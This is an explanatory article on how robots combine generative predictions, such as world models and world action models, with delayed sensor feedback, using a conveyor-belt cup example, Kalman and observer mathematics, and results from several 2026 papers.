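# Combining generative predictions with sensor feedback in robot control

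## What does it mean for a robot to act on a generated prediction?

Robot control means turning sensor readings into motor commands, many times a second. A growing number of robots do part of this with a generative model, a neural network that produces samples resembling its training data, such as sentences, video frames or arm movements. Some of the models used in robots output only movements, while others also output a short video predicting what the cameras will record as the robot carries out those movements. The video can look natural and still be false, because the model doesn't check it against the world. Checking it requires a sensor reading, which usually arrives after the arm has moved.

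### A cup on a belt

In a hypothetical but realistic example, a robot arm picks cups off a conveyor belt that runs at 20 centimetres per second. Each cup is 8 centimetres wide, and the gripper opens to 10. From a single camera image, the model computes fifty target positions for the arm, which cover the next second of movement. Roboticists call such a sequence, produced by one call to the model, an action chunk. The model also generates frames that show the fingers closing around the cup and the cup rising with the gripper. But the belt doubles its speed just after the camera takes the image, and the gripper misses the cup.

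| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Observe | The camera photographs the cup on the belt. |
| 0.2 s | Predict | The model returns the chunk and the frames of a rising cup. |
| 0.2–1.2 s | Act | The arm follows the chunk. At 0.6 s the fingers close, 12 cm behind the cup, and the arm lifts. |
| 1.2 s | Measure | A second photograph shows an empty gripper and a cup far down the belt. |
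| 1.2 s | Compare | The predicted cup is 15 cm above the belt, the photographed one 0 cm. |
| 1.4 s | Correct | The model returns a new chunk, computed from the second photograph. |

The inference delay is the 0.2 seconds between a photograph and the actions computed from it. From 0.2 to 1.2 seconds, the arm moves on a prediction that no photograph has confirmed, and for the last 0.6 seconds it makes the lifting motion without the cup. The residual, also called the innovation in control theory, is the measured value minus the predicted value, here minus 15 centimetres of height.

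A system runs in open loop when it acts without using new measurements, and in closed loop when new measurements change what it does. The arm is in closed loop with respect to its own posture, because servo loops in its joints measure the joint angles up to a thousand times a second and correct the motors. It is in open loop with respect to the cup until the second photograph. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey that compares robot learning with the nervous system, calls the policy (the learned component that chooses the actions) blind during the executed part of each chunk. If something disturbs the arm in mid-chunk, only the servos respond, and they hold the commanded positions whether or not that is appropriate. A sensor for the finger gap could have revealed the miss at 0.6 seconds, since the fingers stop 8 centimetres apart on a cup and close completely without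 one, but some component would have had to compare the reading with an expected value.

Laboratory tests have produced false predictions much like the one in the belt example. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with movements that a Franka arm had used to pick up and place a cup. They altered the movements, ran them on the arm to confirm that they now failed, and fed them to a video-predicting model that they had adapted to the scene using only successful demonstrations. In one case the gripper released the cup, but the model's frames showed it still in the grasp. For 65 of 71 confirmed failures, an automatic measure of image similarity rated the prediction closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. Human raters classed fewer predictions as successes than the measure did. On a separate set of 15 failing movements, the measure classed 13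 predictions as successes, while the majority of three raters classed 8 as successes.

### State, scene and action

The word "prediction" covers three different things in a robot: the present state of the world, the future scene, and the action.

A robot has to predict the present because its sensors show only part of it. A camera image doesn't show the cup's weight or its far side, and a single image doesn't show speed. The robot has to infer these from what it has seen and done so far. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can compress that history into a belief state, a running summary that it uses to make predictions. In most current systems this summary is a latent state, the compact list of numbers that a network produces when it encodes an observation. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels holds 921,600 numbers, and a latent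 state can be far shorter. Many methods compare predictions with measurements as latent states, including the similarity measure that Xu and colleagues used.

A world model predicts how a scene will change, usually given the robot's actions. The term is in fashion and its edges are loose. Yann LeCun, who founded a company to build such models, called it a buzzword in a podcast that O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, quotes, and offered a plain meaning: something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions." Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, write the one-step version as

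ô(t+1) ~ p( · | o(t), a(t) ),

where o(t) is the current observation, a(t) a candidate action, and ô(t+1) the predicted next observation. The sign "~" means that the model draws the prediction at random from a probability distribution. A world model of this kind cannot move a robot by itself. Some other component has to propose actions and choose among them.

Most robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations, so they choose an action by predicting what the demonstrator would do next. A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" to actions, without necessarily predicting future images. A world action model (WAM) predicts future observations and the robot's actions together. Li's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* similarly divides the field into renderers that output pixels, simulators that output states, and planners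 that output actions.

The difference between a VLA and a WAM matters for error detection. With either model, the gripper could have closed without gripping the cup. The WAM would have predicted an image of the cup rising, which the robot can compare with the next camera image. A pure VLA provides only arm positions, which can't reveal the failed grasp because the arm reached them exactly. Some WAMs, however, learn from video prediction during training but don't generate video when they run. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) gives Fast-WAM as an example. Learning to predict video may help such a model choose better actions, but the robot has no predicted frame to check.

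### Why the robot cannot wait for its sensors

The arm cannot rely only on sensor measurements to grasp a cup on the moving belt, because each measurement is already old when it arrives. Using a measurement unaltered amounts to predicting, poorly, that the cup has stayed where the camera recorded it. The open gripper leaves one centimetre of clearance on each side of the cup, and even at its normal speed the belt moves one centimetre in 50 milliseconds. Without a better prediction, everything from the exposure of the image to the closing of the fingers would have to fit into that time.

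Large models are much too slow. Zhang and Deng report that one pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the joint servos need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. WAMs that generate video before acting take 0.3 to 1.2 seconds per chunk, during which the cup moves 6 to 24 centimetres, and the largest video model takes up to 5 seconds. According to The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, DreamZero, a WAM built on a large video generator, makes about seven predictions a second, compared with around fifty for traditional controllers. The newest systems are faster. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, has a "Turbo" version that needs about 124 milliseconds per action prediction, according to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The cup moves two and a half centimetres in that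 time.

Faster computers would shorten the delay but would not solve two other problems, noise and occlusion. If each photograph locates the cup to within 2 millimetres, the measured positions of a stationary cup can differ by 4 millimetres between two photographs taken 20 milliseconds apart. That difference looks like a speed of 20 centimetres per second, the same as the belt's. A robot can smooth out this noise only by assuming something about how cups move. Occlusion occurs as the descending gripper hides the cup from an overhead camera, just when the contact determines whether the grasp succeeds.

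People face the same difficulty. Zhang and Deng report that a visual correction to a reaching movement begins 100 to 150 milliseconds after the target moves, long enough for the hand to travel several centimetres. According to a leading account, the cerebellum predicts the current state of the limb from a copy of the motor command, and delayed vision then corrects the prediction, much as in a Kalman filter (the standard engineering method for merging a prediction with a measurement). Wang and colleagues note that a person about to lift a cup anticipates its weight and shapes the hand before contact, but that this anticipation is coarse and rarely pictorial. The case for predicting is therefore much stronger than the case for generating video while the robot acts.

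### One sample, usually without an error bar

Long before generative models existed, controllers used predictions that came mostly from equations. For the belt, the equation is x(t) = x(0) + vt, so the cup's position is its starting position plus speed times time. If the speed is known to be 20 centimetres per second, give or take 1, then after 0.6 seconds the cup should be 12 centimetres along, give or take 0.6. In the example, the cup is at 24. The equation's prediction is as wrong as the generated video's because neither included the change of speed. But the equation's error is twenty times its stated margin, and a controller can use that ratio to conclude that something has gone wrong.

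A generative model also represents a range of possible futures, but each run returns only one. If the model assigns a 70 percent chance to a grasp and 30 percent to a miss, about seven runs in ten will show a clean grasp, but a single run won't show how likely that outcome is. The robot would have to run the model repeatedly and count the grasps to estimate that probability. Twenty runs would give an estimate with a standard error of about ten percentage points. At 0.3 seconds each, twenty consecutive runs would take six seconds, and the cup would move more than a metre in that time.

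Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, note that the standard methods for measuring a network's uncertainty need many passes through the model or several copies of it, which usually takes too much computation when the model has billions of parameters. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) describes itself as the first attempt to quantify the uncertainty of video models. Its opening example is a model that was asked for a video of "Jeff Einstein" and generated one of Albert Einstein. Mei and colleagues add a small second network that reads the video model's internal features and estimates the probability that each small patch of each frame is accurate to within a chosen tolerance. On robot data, it produces heat maps of doubtful regions in a single pass. A usable error measure is therefore possible, but developers have to build and calibrate it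 separately.

Counting samples also has the weakness that the count describes the distribution the model has learned, which may not match what happens on the belt. More computing power would not fix this. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MiraBench* that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model can learn a strong bias toward predicting success that outweighs the action it is given. Twenty clean grasps in twenty runs could reflect a training set with hardly any misses.

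A physics model's margins cover only the uncertainties that someone thought to include, and the model needs values for friction, mass and shape that a robot in a kitchen rarely has. A video model doesn't need these values as explicit inputs, and it can produce realistic footage of things that are hard to write equations for, such as soft objects that deform. Because of these advantages, roboticists accept video models even though their predictions lack error bars.

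### From internal models to world action models

科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, traces the idea of a world model to the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the brain holds a small-scale model of the outside world and uses it to rehearse events. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, find similar ideas in the control theory of the 1970s. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and in 1978 Jacques Richalet and colleagues described industrial controllers that chose their commands by predicting the plant's response. Neural networks later made it possible to learn such models from images. Deep Visual Foresight predicted future pixels from a robot's actions and used those predictions to plan. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published *World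 Models*, in which an agent could practise inside an environment that its own model had generated. PlaNet then planned in latent states, so it did not need to generate an image at every step.

In 2023 researchers began using video generators directly in robot control. UniPi generated a video of the task and derived the actions from it, while GR-1, after pretraining on video, predicted future images and actions together. VLAs developed over the same period, and *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) describes WAMs as combining three lines of work, on executable actions, on language, and on predicting how the world changes. *World Action Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had sorted about a hundred papers by May 2026, according to The Decoder. In November NVIDIA presented GR00T 2 at the Conference on Robot Learning. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), written for the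 company, lists WAMs among the new open technologies NVIDIA presented there. GR00T 2 uses a single network to predict future frames and actions. Its training data explain much of the interest in this design, since they include about 403,000 hours of first-person human video and only 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots. Human video contains no motor commands, so a model can learn from it directly only if it predicts frames as well as actions. 易 reports that as NVIDIA increased the amount of human video, the model's progress score on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50 to 70 percent.

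## How are a prediction and a measurement combined into one estimate?

A prediction and a photograph rarely give a robot the same value for a quantity, so control engineers take a weighted average of the two. The weights depend on how large the errors of each value usually are. If the predicted position of the cup is 10 centimetres along the belt and the position in the photograph is 12, the robot aims the gripper between them. Using only one value would discard either the photograph or what the robot knows about the belt.

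### The Kalman update

Rudolf Kalman published the standard way of choosing the weights in 1960. It needs a variance for each value, which is the average squared error over many repetitions. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of an error in centimetres. Let x̂ be the predicted position, with variance P, and y the measured position, with variance R. The estimate starts at the prediction and moves a fraction K of the way towards the measurement:

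estimate = x̂ + K(y − x̂).

The term in brackets is the residual, and K is the feedback gain. The estimate equals the prediction when K is 0 and the measurement when K is 1.

The best gain is the one that leaves the estimate with the smallest variance. Rearranging the formula gives (1 − K)x̂ + Ky, so the error of the estimate is (1 − K) times the prediction's error plus K times the measurement's error. If both errors average zero and have nothing to do with each other, the variance of the estimate is

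V = (1 − K)²P + K²R.

V is smallest where its slope with respect to K is zero, which means −2(1 − K)P + 2KR = 0. Solving for K gives

K = P/(P + R), and then V = PR/(P + R) = (1 − K)P.

V is always smaller than both P and R, so even a poor sensor improves the estimate a little.

For the cup, suppose the prediction has a variance of 4 square centimetres and the photograph a variance of 1. The gain is 4/5 = 0.8, the estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6 centimetres, and its variance is 0.8. If the cup is really at 12, fingers centred on 11.6 are 0.4 centimetres off, which is within the gripper's clearance. The filter then moves the estimate along with the belt and increases its variance, because the belt's speed is also uncertain. If the gripper hides the cup for a while, the variance keeps growing, and the gain for the next photograph is close to 1.

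If the prediction is no better than before but its stated variance is 0.1 instead of 4, the gain drops to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and the estimate to about 10.2 centimetres. The cup is at 12, so one of the fingers comes down on top of it. The filter also assigns its result a variance of 0.09, although the formula for V gives 3.3 with the true variance of 4. The camera worked perfectly, but the false variance made the robot give its measurement little weight. If the false variance stays at 0.1 and the cup stands still, the estimate needs eight photographs to come within a centimetre of the cup, whereas the correct gain needs one. Statistical tests on a series of residuals can reveal a false variance, but this single residual is 1.9 times its expected standard deviation and would hardly stand out.

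### Observers with a fixed gain

A Kalman filter computes its gain from P and R. David Luenberger described a simpler device in 1964, the observer, in which the designer fixes the gain in advance:

x̂(t+1) = f(x̂(t), a(t)) + L(y(t) − x̂(t)).

Here f is the model's prediction from the current estimate and the action, and L is the gain. The designer chooses L based on how quickly an error should disappear. For a single position, with a perfect model and a noiseless sensor, each step multiplies the error by 1 − L, so a gain of 0.5 halves it. With a gain between 1 and 2, the estimate jumps back and forth across the true value as it converges, and with a gain above 2, the error grows.

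A high gain lets more sensor noise into the estimate. If a camera locates a stationary cup with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, an observer with a gain of 0.8 still leaves 1.6 millimetres of jitter. A gain of 0.1 reduces the jitter to about 0.5 millimetres but takes seven steps to halve an error. The Kalman gain is the best compromise between noise and speed of correction when P and R are right. An observer needs neither P nor R, so it is attractive for models that cannot supply them.

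### What a generative network lacks

A video model cannot be used directly in the Kalman update because it usually does not provide a variance for its predictions. An added error measure like that of Mei and colleagues would have to be calibrated to match the squared errors the robot encounters.

Averaging also works badly when the possible outcomes fall into separate groups. The Kalman update suits Gaussian errors, which follow a bell curve around a single most likely value. A model might predict a 70 percent chance that the robot grasps the cup and holds it 15 centimetres above the belt, and a 30 percent chance that it misses and the cup stays on the belt. The average prediction is then 10.5 centimetres, a height the cup won't be at in either case.

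The third difficulty is that a latent state has no physical units. In *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, An, Jia and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear readout to their own models' latent states to test how much position information they contained. In a simulated task where an arm fits a square nut over a peg, the readout located the nut with a typical error of about 3 centimetres, three times the clearance of the gripper on the belt. The latent state also encodes features such as lighting and background, so switching on a lamp can produce a residual even when nothing has moved.

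PlaNet and its successor Dreamer deal with these difficulties by learning the correction step. Their recurrent network carries a summary of the past from step to step and computes two probability distributions for the current latent state. The prior depends on the summary and the last action, while the posterior also depends on the new camera image. Training requires the posterior to hold enough information to reconstruct the image and penalises differences between the two distributions, so the prior learns to predict the posterior. In operation, the robot uses the posterior when it has an image and the prior when it plans ahead. The network has learned from its training data how far an image should shift the latent state, so nobody sets a gain.

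That learned correction, like the prediction, can fail in unfamiliar conditions. An and colleagues trained a PlaNet-style model on 50 demonstrations for each of three simulated tasks and tested it outside the training conditions. Including the images cut its prediction error by only 3 to 8 percent. Adding a Kalman filter, with a gain estimated from data, to an ordinary predictor cut that predictor's error by 25 to 45 percent. Fifty demonstrations are very few for a network that has to learn its own correction, so the comparison applies mainly to small data sets.

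### The Feedback World Model

An and colleagues use an observer to correct a trained world model without changing its parameters. The ordinary model f predicts the next latent state from the latest observed latent state z(t) and a candidate action chunk A(t). It doesn't use its past prediction errors, so it can repeat the same error at every step. The Feedback World Model adds a memory of those errors.

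The memory is a second latent state, the belief z̄(t), which equals the first observation at the start. At each step the program computes the residual between the observation and the belief, and adds a share of it to the model's prediction:

e(t) = z(t) − z̄(t)

corrected prediction = f(z(t), A(t)) + δt·L·e(t),

where δt is the time between updates and L the feedback gain. After the robot has moved, the belief changes by the amount that the corrected prediction implied. But it does so from its own previous value, and the program never resets it to the observation. The distance between belief and observation therefore holds a running record of what the model has missed.

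Suppose the latent state is just the position of a cup that the gripper drags across a table. At every step the cup slips and travels 1 centimetre less than the model predicts. With δt·L = 0.5, the error sizes are as follows.

| Step | Residual between belief and observation | Correction | Error of the corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 0 cm | 1 cm |
| 2 | 1 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm |
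| 3 | 1.5 cm | 0.75 cm | 0.25 cm |
| 4 | 1.75 cm | 0.875 cm | 0.125 cm |
| Limit | 2 cm | 1 cm | 0 cm |

The prediction becomes accurate, but the belief ends up 2 centimetres away from the cup. A Kalman filter would use its estimate as the best guess of where the cup is. The Feedback World Model uses the camera's noisy measurement as the best guess instead, and uses the belief only to calculate how much to add to the next prediction.

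The mathematics behind the table is short. If Δ(t) is the error in the model's predicted rate of change, the residual follows

e(t+1) = (1 − δt·L)·e(t) + δt·Δ(t).

An and colleagues prove that the residual eventually stays within γ/L, where γ is the largest value of Δ, and that the error of the corrected prediction goes to zero. The proof assumes that δt·L lies between 0 and 2, that Δ is bounded, and that Δ settles to a constant. In the example, with steps of one second, γ is 1 centimetre per second and L is 0.5, which gives the 2 centimetres in the last row. For latent states with many dimensions, L is a matrix, and the bound uses its smallest eigenvalue.

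The last assumption is the hardest to meet. If the cup stops slipping after step 4, the program still applies a correction of 0.94 centimetres, although the prediction would now be exactly right without it. If the cup instead starts to move 1 centimetre too far, the correction makes the prediction wrong by almost 2 centimetres instead of 1. Δ did not settle in the experiments. During the last third of each simulated episode, its size typically still varied by 11 to 21 percent around its mean, and in one kitchen task it fell towards the middle of the episode and then rose again. The theorem explains why the method can remove a steady error, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy on these tasks.

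The choice of gain shows the same limit. On four simulated household tasks with δt at 0.75 seconds, every gain from 0.02 to 0.5 reduced the prediction error, by 8 to 25 percent. A gain of 1 increased it by 9 to 20 percent, even though δt·L was then 0.75, well within the range where the proof holds. This is probably because a high gain carries over errors specific to a single step.

### Better predictions and better actions

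An and colleagues used the corrected predictions to steer a diffusion policy, a network that produces an action chunk by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in stages. During the last stages, the world model predicts the latent state that the candidate chunk would lead to. The program then finds the most similar latent state in the demonstrations and adjusts the chunk slightly so that its predicted outcome is closer to that state. The full method adds action-aware guidance, which weights each dimension of the latent state by how strongly the robot's actions affect it, so that lighting and background count for less.

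Most tests started the arm in positions that were not in the demonstrations. Feedback reduced the prediction error most when a real robot opened a drawer, which gave the headline figure of "up to 76.4%". The reduction was 65.4 percent when the robot picked up a peach, 73.3 percent in the simulated nut task, and between 15 and 36 percent on the other six simulated tasks.

Success rates rose by less. Averaged over the seven simulated tasks, the policy alone succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, guidance with the uncorrected world model in 43 percent, and the full method in 52 percent. Retraining the world model on additional robot runs gave 45 percent. On three of the tasks, An and colleagues also measured feedback without the action-aware weights:

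| Task | Policy alone | Uncorrected guidance | With feedback | With feedback and action-aware weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (nut on peg) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Transport (two arms) | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Feedback and the weights each contributed about half of the gain over uncorrected guidance. On the nut task, feedback removed nearly three quarters of the prediction error, but success stayed at 40 percent. The remaining error may have been in the few dimensions that matter for the grasp, or the guidance may have used an accurate prediction poorly. Either way, average prediction error is a weak guide to how well a robot will act. The full method also did worse than the policy alone in two of twenty combinations of household task and disturbance. In one of these, a stove task under changed lighting, success fell from 50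 to 40 percent.

The real-robot trials used one arm of a two-armed R1 Lite robot, with 50 demonstrations for the peach task and 65 for the drawer task. From unfamiliar starting positions, the full method raised success from 40 to 80 percent on the peach and from 20 to 70 percent on the drawer. From familiar positions, it added five percentage points on each task. These gains are relative to the unguided policy, so they include any benefit guidance provides without feedback. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the 80 percent result is compatible with a true rate from about 58 to 92 percent.

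Feedback took about 15 milliseconds to compute per chunk of fifteen actions, compared with 484 for the policy and another 525 for the guidance. The guided robot would therefore need about a second per chunk, and the cup on the belt moves 20 centimetres in that time. The same kind of correction also works on Fast-WAM-Joint, a large WAM that still predicts future frames when it runs. An and colleagues kept a moving average of past residuals and added half of it to each new prediction. The error fell by 18 percent from unfamiliar starting positions, and success rose from 77.1 to 81.4 percent.

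### A policy that receives only residuals

In the Feedback World Model, the camera image still goes directly into the predictor. *PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) removes that input. Its policy is a small recurrent network that predicts image features, joint angles and the next action from an instruction and its own latent state. Measurements are only compared with the network's predictions, and the residuals are used to revise the latent state.

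At each control step, the program uses the last 40 steps to adjust the latent variables ten times. Each adjustment reduces the sum of the squared residuals for images and joint angles and a penalty for moving the latent variables away from the values the network predicted. Like the prediction's variance in the Kalman update, the penalty keeps the estimate from following every measurement too closely. The network then computes the action from the revised state. One step takes 46 milliseconds on a fast graphics card.

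With this design, all sensory feedback can be switched off without retraining, by making no adjustments. Sawada and Kasahara did so on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. With correction, the policy succeeded in 83 to 89 percent of attempts on the three groups of short tasks and in 41 percent on the long ones. Without correction, and so without using its cameras or joint sensors, the robot still succeeded in 74 to 79 percent of attempts on the short tasks and 28 percent on the long ones. The scenes in the short tasks must therefore hardly vary, which makes these tasks a poor test of the value of feedback.

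False measurements did more damage than missing ones. When Sawada and Kasahara replaced a quarter of the joint readings with readings from an unrelated episode, success on the object-handling tasks fell by 50 percentage points, to far below the result with no feedback. Replacing half of the images lowered success by less than five points. The program gave both kinds of residual a fixed weight, so it could not reduce the influence of a faulty sensor. This amounts to setting too small a variance on the measurement, the opposite of the overconfident predictor's error.

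PredVLA has only 0.68 million trainable parameters. It averages 75 percent success over all four groups of tasks, compared with 20 percent for a Transformer of similar size trained on the same demonstrations. Large pretrained VLAs exceed 95 percent on LIBERO. The experiments were all in simulation and used a separate network for each group of tasks.

### Active inference

A residual can also disappear because the world changes to match the prediction. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats perception and movement as two ways of reducing the same quantity, the free energy. For a single position with Gaussian errors, and leaving out constants, the free energy is

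F = ½[(y − μ)²/R + (μ − x̂)²/P],

where μ is the estimate. Choosing the μ that makes F smallest gives exactly the Kalman estimate, 11.6 centimetres for the cup. But an agent that can move can also reduce F by changing y. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, proposed that animals do both, and that they need no separate notion of reward. An animal predicts the sensations it would have in the states it normally occupies, and then acts so that it has them.

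In one simulation, the agent's model predicted that it would move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping, chaotic path. An object left alone in the simulated environment would instead come to rest. Because the model's predictions had a tiny stated variance, the residuals drove the agent's actions until it followed the path. It kept to the path even when an outside force pushed it, but when action was switched off, the force pushed it off the path.

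In *Predictions not commands*, Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012) applied the idea to the spinal cord. On their account, the brain sends the muscles a prediction of how the limb will feel once it has moved, and reflexes contract the muscles until the feeling matches the prediction. The brain should correct its predictions about the outside world but leave the reflexes to fulfil those about the limb.

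This creates a conflict at the start of every movement, because sensory signals indicate that the limb is still. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, argue that the brain resolves it by temporarily giving those signals less weight. On this account, moving requires the same overconfidence that ruined the estimate of the cup's position. The reduced weight also makes a person who is moving worse at noticing outside touches. Their simulation reproduced a known illusion in which people press too hard when they try to match a force by pressing on themselves.

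Roboticists have built controllers on this principle. *Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots* (2019) describes the first such model on a humanoid, an iCub that reached for objects and followed them with its head. According to the survey *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021), the designer writes the goal into the model's expected motion, so any distance from the goal produces a residual, which makes the robot move.

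### When acting on a prediction preserves an error

Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2022) show in *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* that when the goal is written into the prediction, the standard controller's estimate of the arm's position settles between the measured position and the goal. They blocked a simulated two-jointed arm on its way to a target. With one joint at −20.3 degrees and its goal at −11.5, the controller's estimate settled at −17.4, although the joint sensor was working. Meanwhile the motor command kept growing, because the controller adds up residuals over time, and the arm overshot its target when the obstacle disappeared.

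Their alternative computes the estimate as a Kalman-style average of the measurement and a prediction of the arm's motion, and uses the goal only to choose the action. In 100 simulated trials with a temporary obstacle, it overshot by 12 percent on average, compared with 44 percent for the standard controller, and the typical error of its estimate was 0.03 degrees instead of 9.7. Without an obstacle, the standard controller had almost no overshoot, while the alternative overshot by 8 percent. On a real Franka arm that a person pushed, pulled and held, the standard controller again overshot heavily.

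A biased belief also makes the residual unreliable as a warning signal, including as a trigger for replanning. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021) found in *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* that the standard controller's residuals rose sharply whenever the goal changed, even though all the sensors were working properly.

Acting to fulfil a prediction is useful when the prediction describes something the robot controls and is meant to bring about. If someone bumps the arm, it should return to its planned position rather than revise the plan to match the bump. Ordinary joint servos already do this, and under simplifying assumptions the standard active inference controller reduces to a common servo law.

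The robot predicted that the cup on the belt would be at 10 centimetres, but the camera measures it at 12. The robot can remove this 2-centimetre residual by moving its estimate to 12 or by pushing the cup back to 10. Pushing is right if the task is to place the cup at the 10-centimetre mark. If 10 was only a forecast of where to grasp, pushing makes the wrong forecast come true and destroys the evidence that the model had the wrong belt speed. Friston and colleagues write of the mismatch between model and environment that "it is this discrepancy that action tries to conceal." A robot with a movable camera could also reduce its residuals by looking at a blank wall. Friston and colleagues discuss the equivalent objection, that an animal should stay in a dark room, and reply that hunger and thirst would soon surprise it. A robot has no such needs unless its designer includes them in the model.

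## How does a generated future become a movement?

A video of a cup rising from a conveyor belt contains no motor commands, so a robot that generates such a video still has to work out how to move its arm. Designers turn a predicted future into a movement in four ways.

| Route | What the model does for the cup | Where real measurements enter |
|---|---|---|
| Video first | Generates frames of the grasp, then infers the arm movement that would produce them | In the images from which each video starts, and in the arm's measured position |
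| Video and actions together | Generates the frames and the arm movement in a single process | In the same two places |
| Search | Predicts the outcomes of several candidate movements and picks the best | In the image from which all the predictions start |
| Video in training only | Outputs the arm movement directly, after learning from video prediction | In the latest image, as in a VLA |

On every route, a new camera image can change the movement only when the model computes new actions.

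### Inferring the action from the video

An inverse dynamics model infers the action that leads from one observation to the next, whereas a world model predicts the observation that follows an action. If the gripper is 5 centimetres above the cup in one frame and 3 in the next, the action is to descend 2 centimetres. UniPi used this method to derive actions from generated video. The approach needs less robot data because the video model can learn how tasks unfold from films of people, and only the inverse dynamics model needs recordings with motor commands.

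Frames don't always determine the action, because some actions look the same on video, such as gripping a rigid cup firmly or weakly. An inverse dynamics model returns an action for any pair of frames, even a physically impossible pair. If the generated cup slides into the gripper by itself, the model may infer only that the gripper should close. The video is generated before the action is chosen, so it is closer to a goal than to a forecast. If the next camera image doesn't match the video, the video may have been unrealistic or the inferred action may have been wrong.

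Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Wrist-Camera Video Diffusion as Generalizable Robot Policies*, replaced much of the learned inference with geometry. A camera on the robot's wrist moves rigidly with the hand, so its future views reveal how the hand has to move. A video generator predicts those views, and a second network, adapted from a model that reconstructs 3D scenes, estimates the path along which a camera would record them. The target pose of the hand at each future moment i is then

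T(i) = T(0) · X · P(i) · X⁻¹,

where T(0) is the hand's current pose, P(i) is the camera's predicted movement from its current position, and X is the fixed offset between camera and hand. Standard kinematics turns the pose into joint angles. The camera's path doesn't determine how far the gripper should open, so the network estimates that separately.

The robot carries out only the first few actions of each plan and then generates a new video from new images. In one trial, the gripper closed too early and pushed a block away. The robot needed no failure detector to recover. It generated the next video from an image showing the block's new position, then reopened its gripper and grasped the block.

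Success averaged 72.5 percent on a Galaxea R1 Pro, 52.5 percent on a Franka and 50 percent on a PiPER-X, with ten trials on each of 12 tasks. The same motion estimator worked on all three robots without retraining. But the video generator had extra training on recordings of the Galaxea's tasks, which may explain part of that robot's higher success rate.

### How real frames replace generated ones

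LingBot-VA, a system from the robotics company Robbyant, learns its inverse dynamics inside one large network. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, divide each prediction into two stages:

ẑ(t+1 … t+K) ~ p( · | z(0 … t), a(0 … t−1) )

a(t … t+K−1) ~ g( · | ẑ(t+1 … t+K), z(0 … t), a(0 … t−1) ).

Here z is the latent state of a camera image, a is an action, K is the number of latent frames in a chunk, and the hat marks generated values. The first stage predicts the next frames from everything the robot has recorded and done so far. The second stage infers the actions from those frames and the same history. The history matters when a pair of frames leaves something unclear, such as whether the gripper is already holding an object.

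The control loop then runs as follows:

1. Encode the first camera image and store it in the context, the memory on which the network bases its predictions.
2. Start from random numbers and remove noise until a rough version of the next four latent frames emerges. The program stops about 60 percent of the way to a clean picture.
3. Generate 16 actions from the rough frames and the context.
4. Carry out the actions and encode the images that the camera records meanwhile.
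5. Add the real frames and the executed actions to the context, and drop the generated frames.
6. Return to step 2.

An ordinary video generator builds each chunk on its own previous output, so its errors accumulate. LingBot-VA replaces its prediction entirely with the measurement, which is equivalent to a gain of 1 in a Kalman update. A false frame therefore influences one chunk of actions and then disappears from the context. The program has both the prediction and the measurement when it makes the replacement, but it doesn't compute the difference between them (the residual), which could serve as a warning.

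To speed up control, Li and colleagues let the robot move while the network was computing the next chunk, before the real images of the current chunk existed. When they left generated frames in the context in place of those images, success on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, fell from 92.9 to 74.3 percent. On tasks with three stages, it fell to 32.9 percent. The network tended to continue its own video and make little use of the latest real image.

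The remedy was to have the network predict the missing frames again from the latest real image and the actions under way. The context still contained generated frames, but they were now based on more recent sensor data. This brought the success rate back to 90.4 percent overall and 85.6 percent on the three-stage tasks. LingBot-VA 2.0 also overlaps prediction and movement.

On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA succeeded in 92.9 percent of attempts in fixed scenes and 91.6 percent in randomised ones. π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, reached 82.7 and 76.8 percent. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in the conference version of *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, also compared the two on six real tasks, with 50 demonstrations and 20 trials for each:

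| Average over six real tasks | LingBot-VA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 59.2% | 39.2% |
| Progress score (credit for completed steps) | 79.2% | 65.4% |

The paper claims that LingBot-VA had the best result on every task and both measures, but its tables contradict this for folding clothes, where LingBot-VA's progress score was 48.8 percent and π0.5's was 62.9 percent. For the breakfast task, the tables list 14 successes in 20 trials for π0.5, although it missed at least one of the ten steps in every trial. It had no successes under the paper's stated rule, so applying that rule would have widened LingBot-VA's lead.

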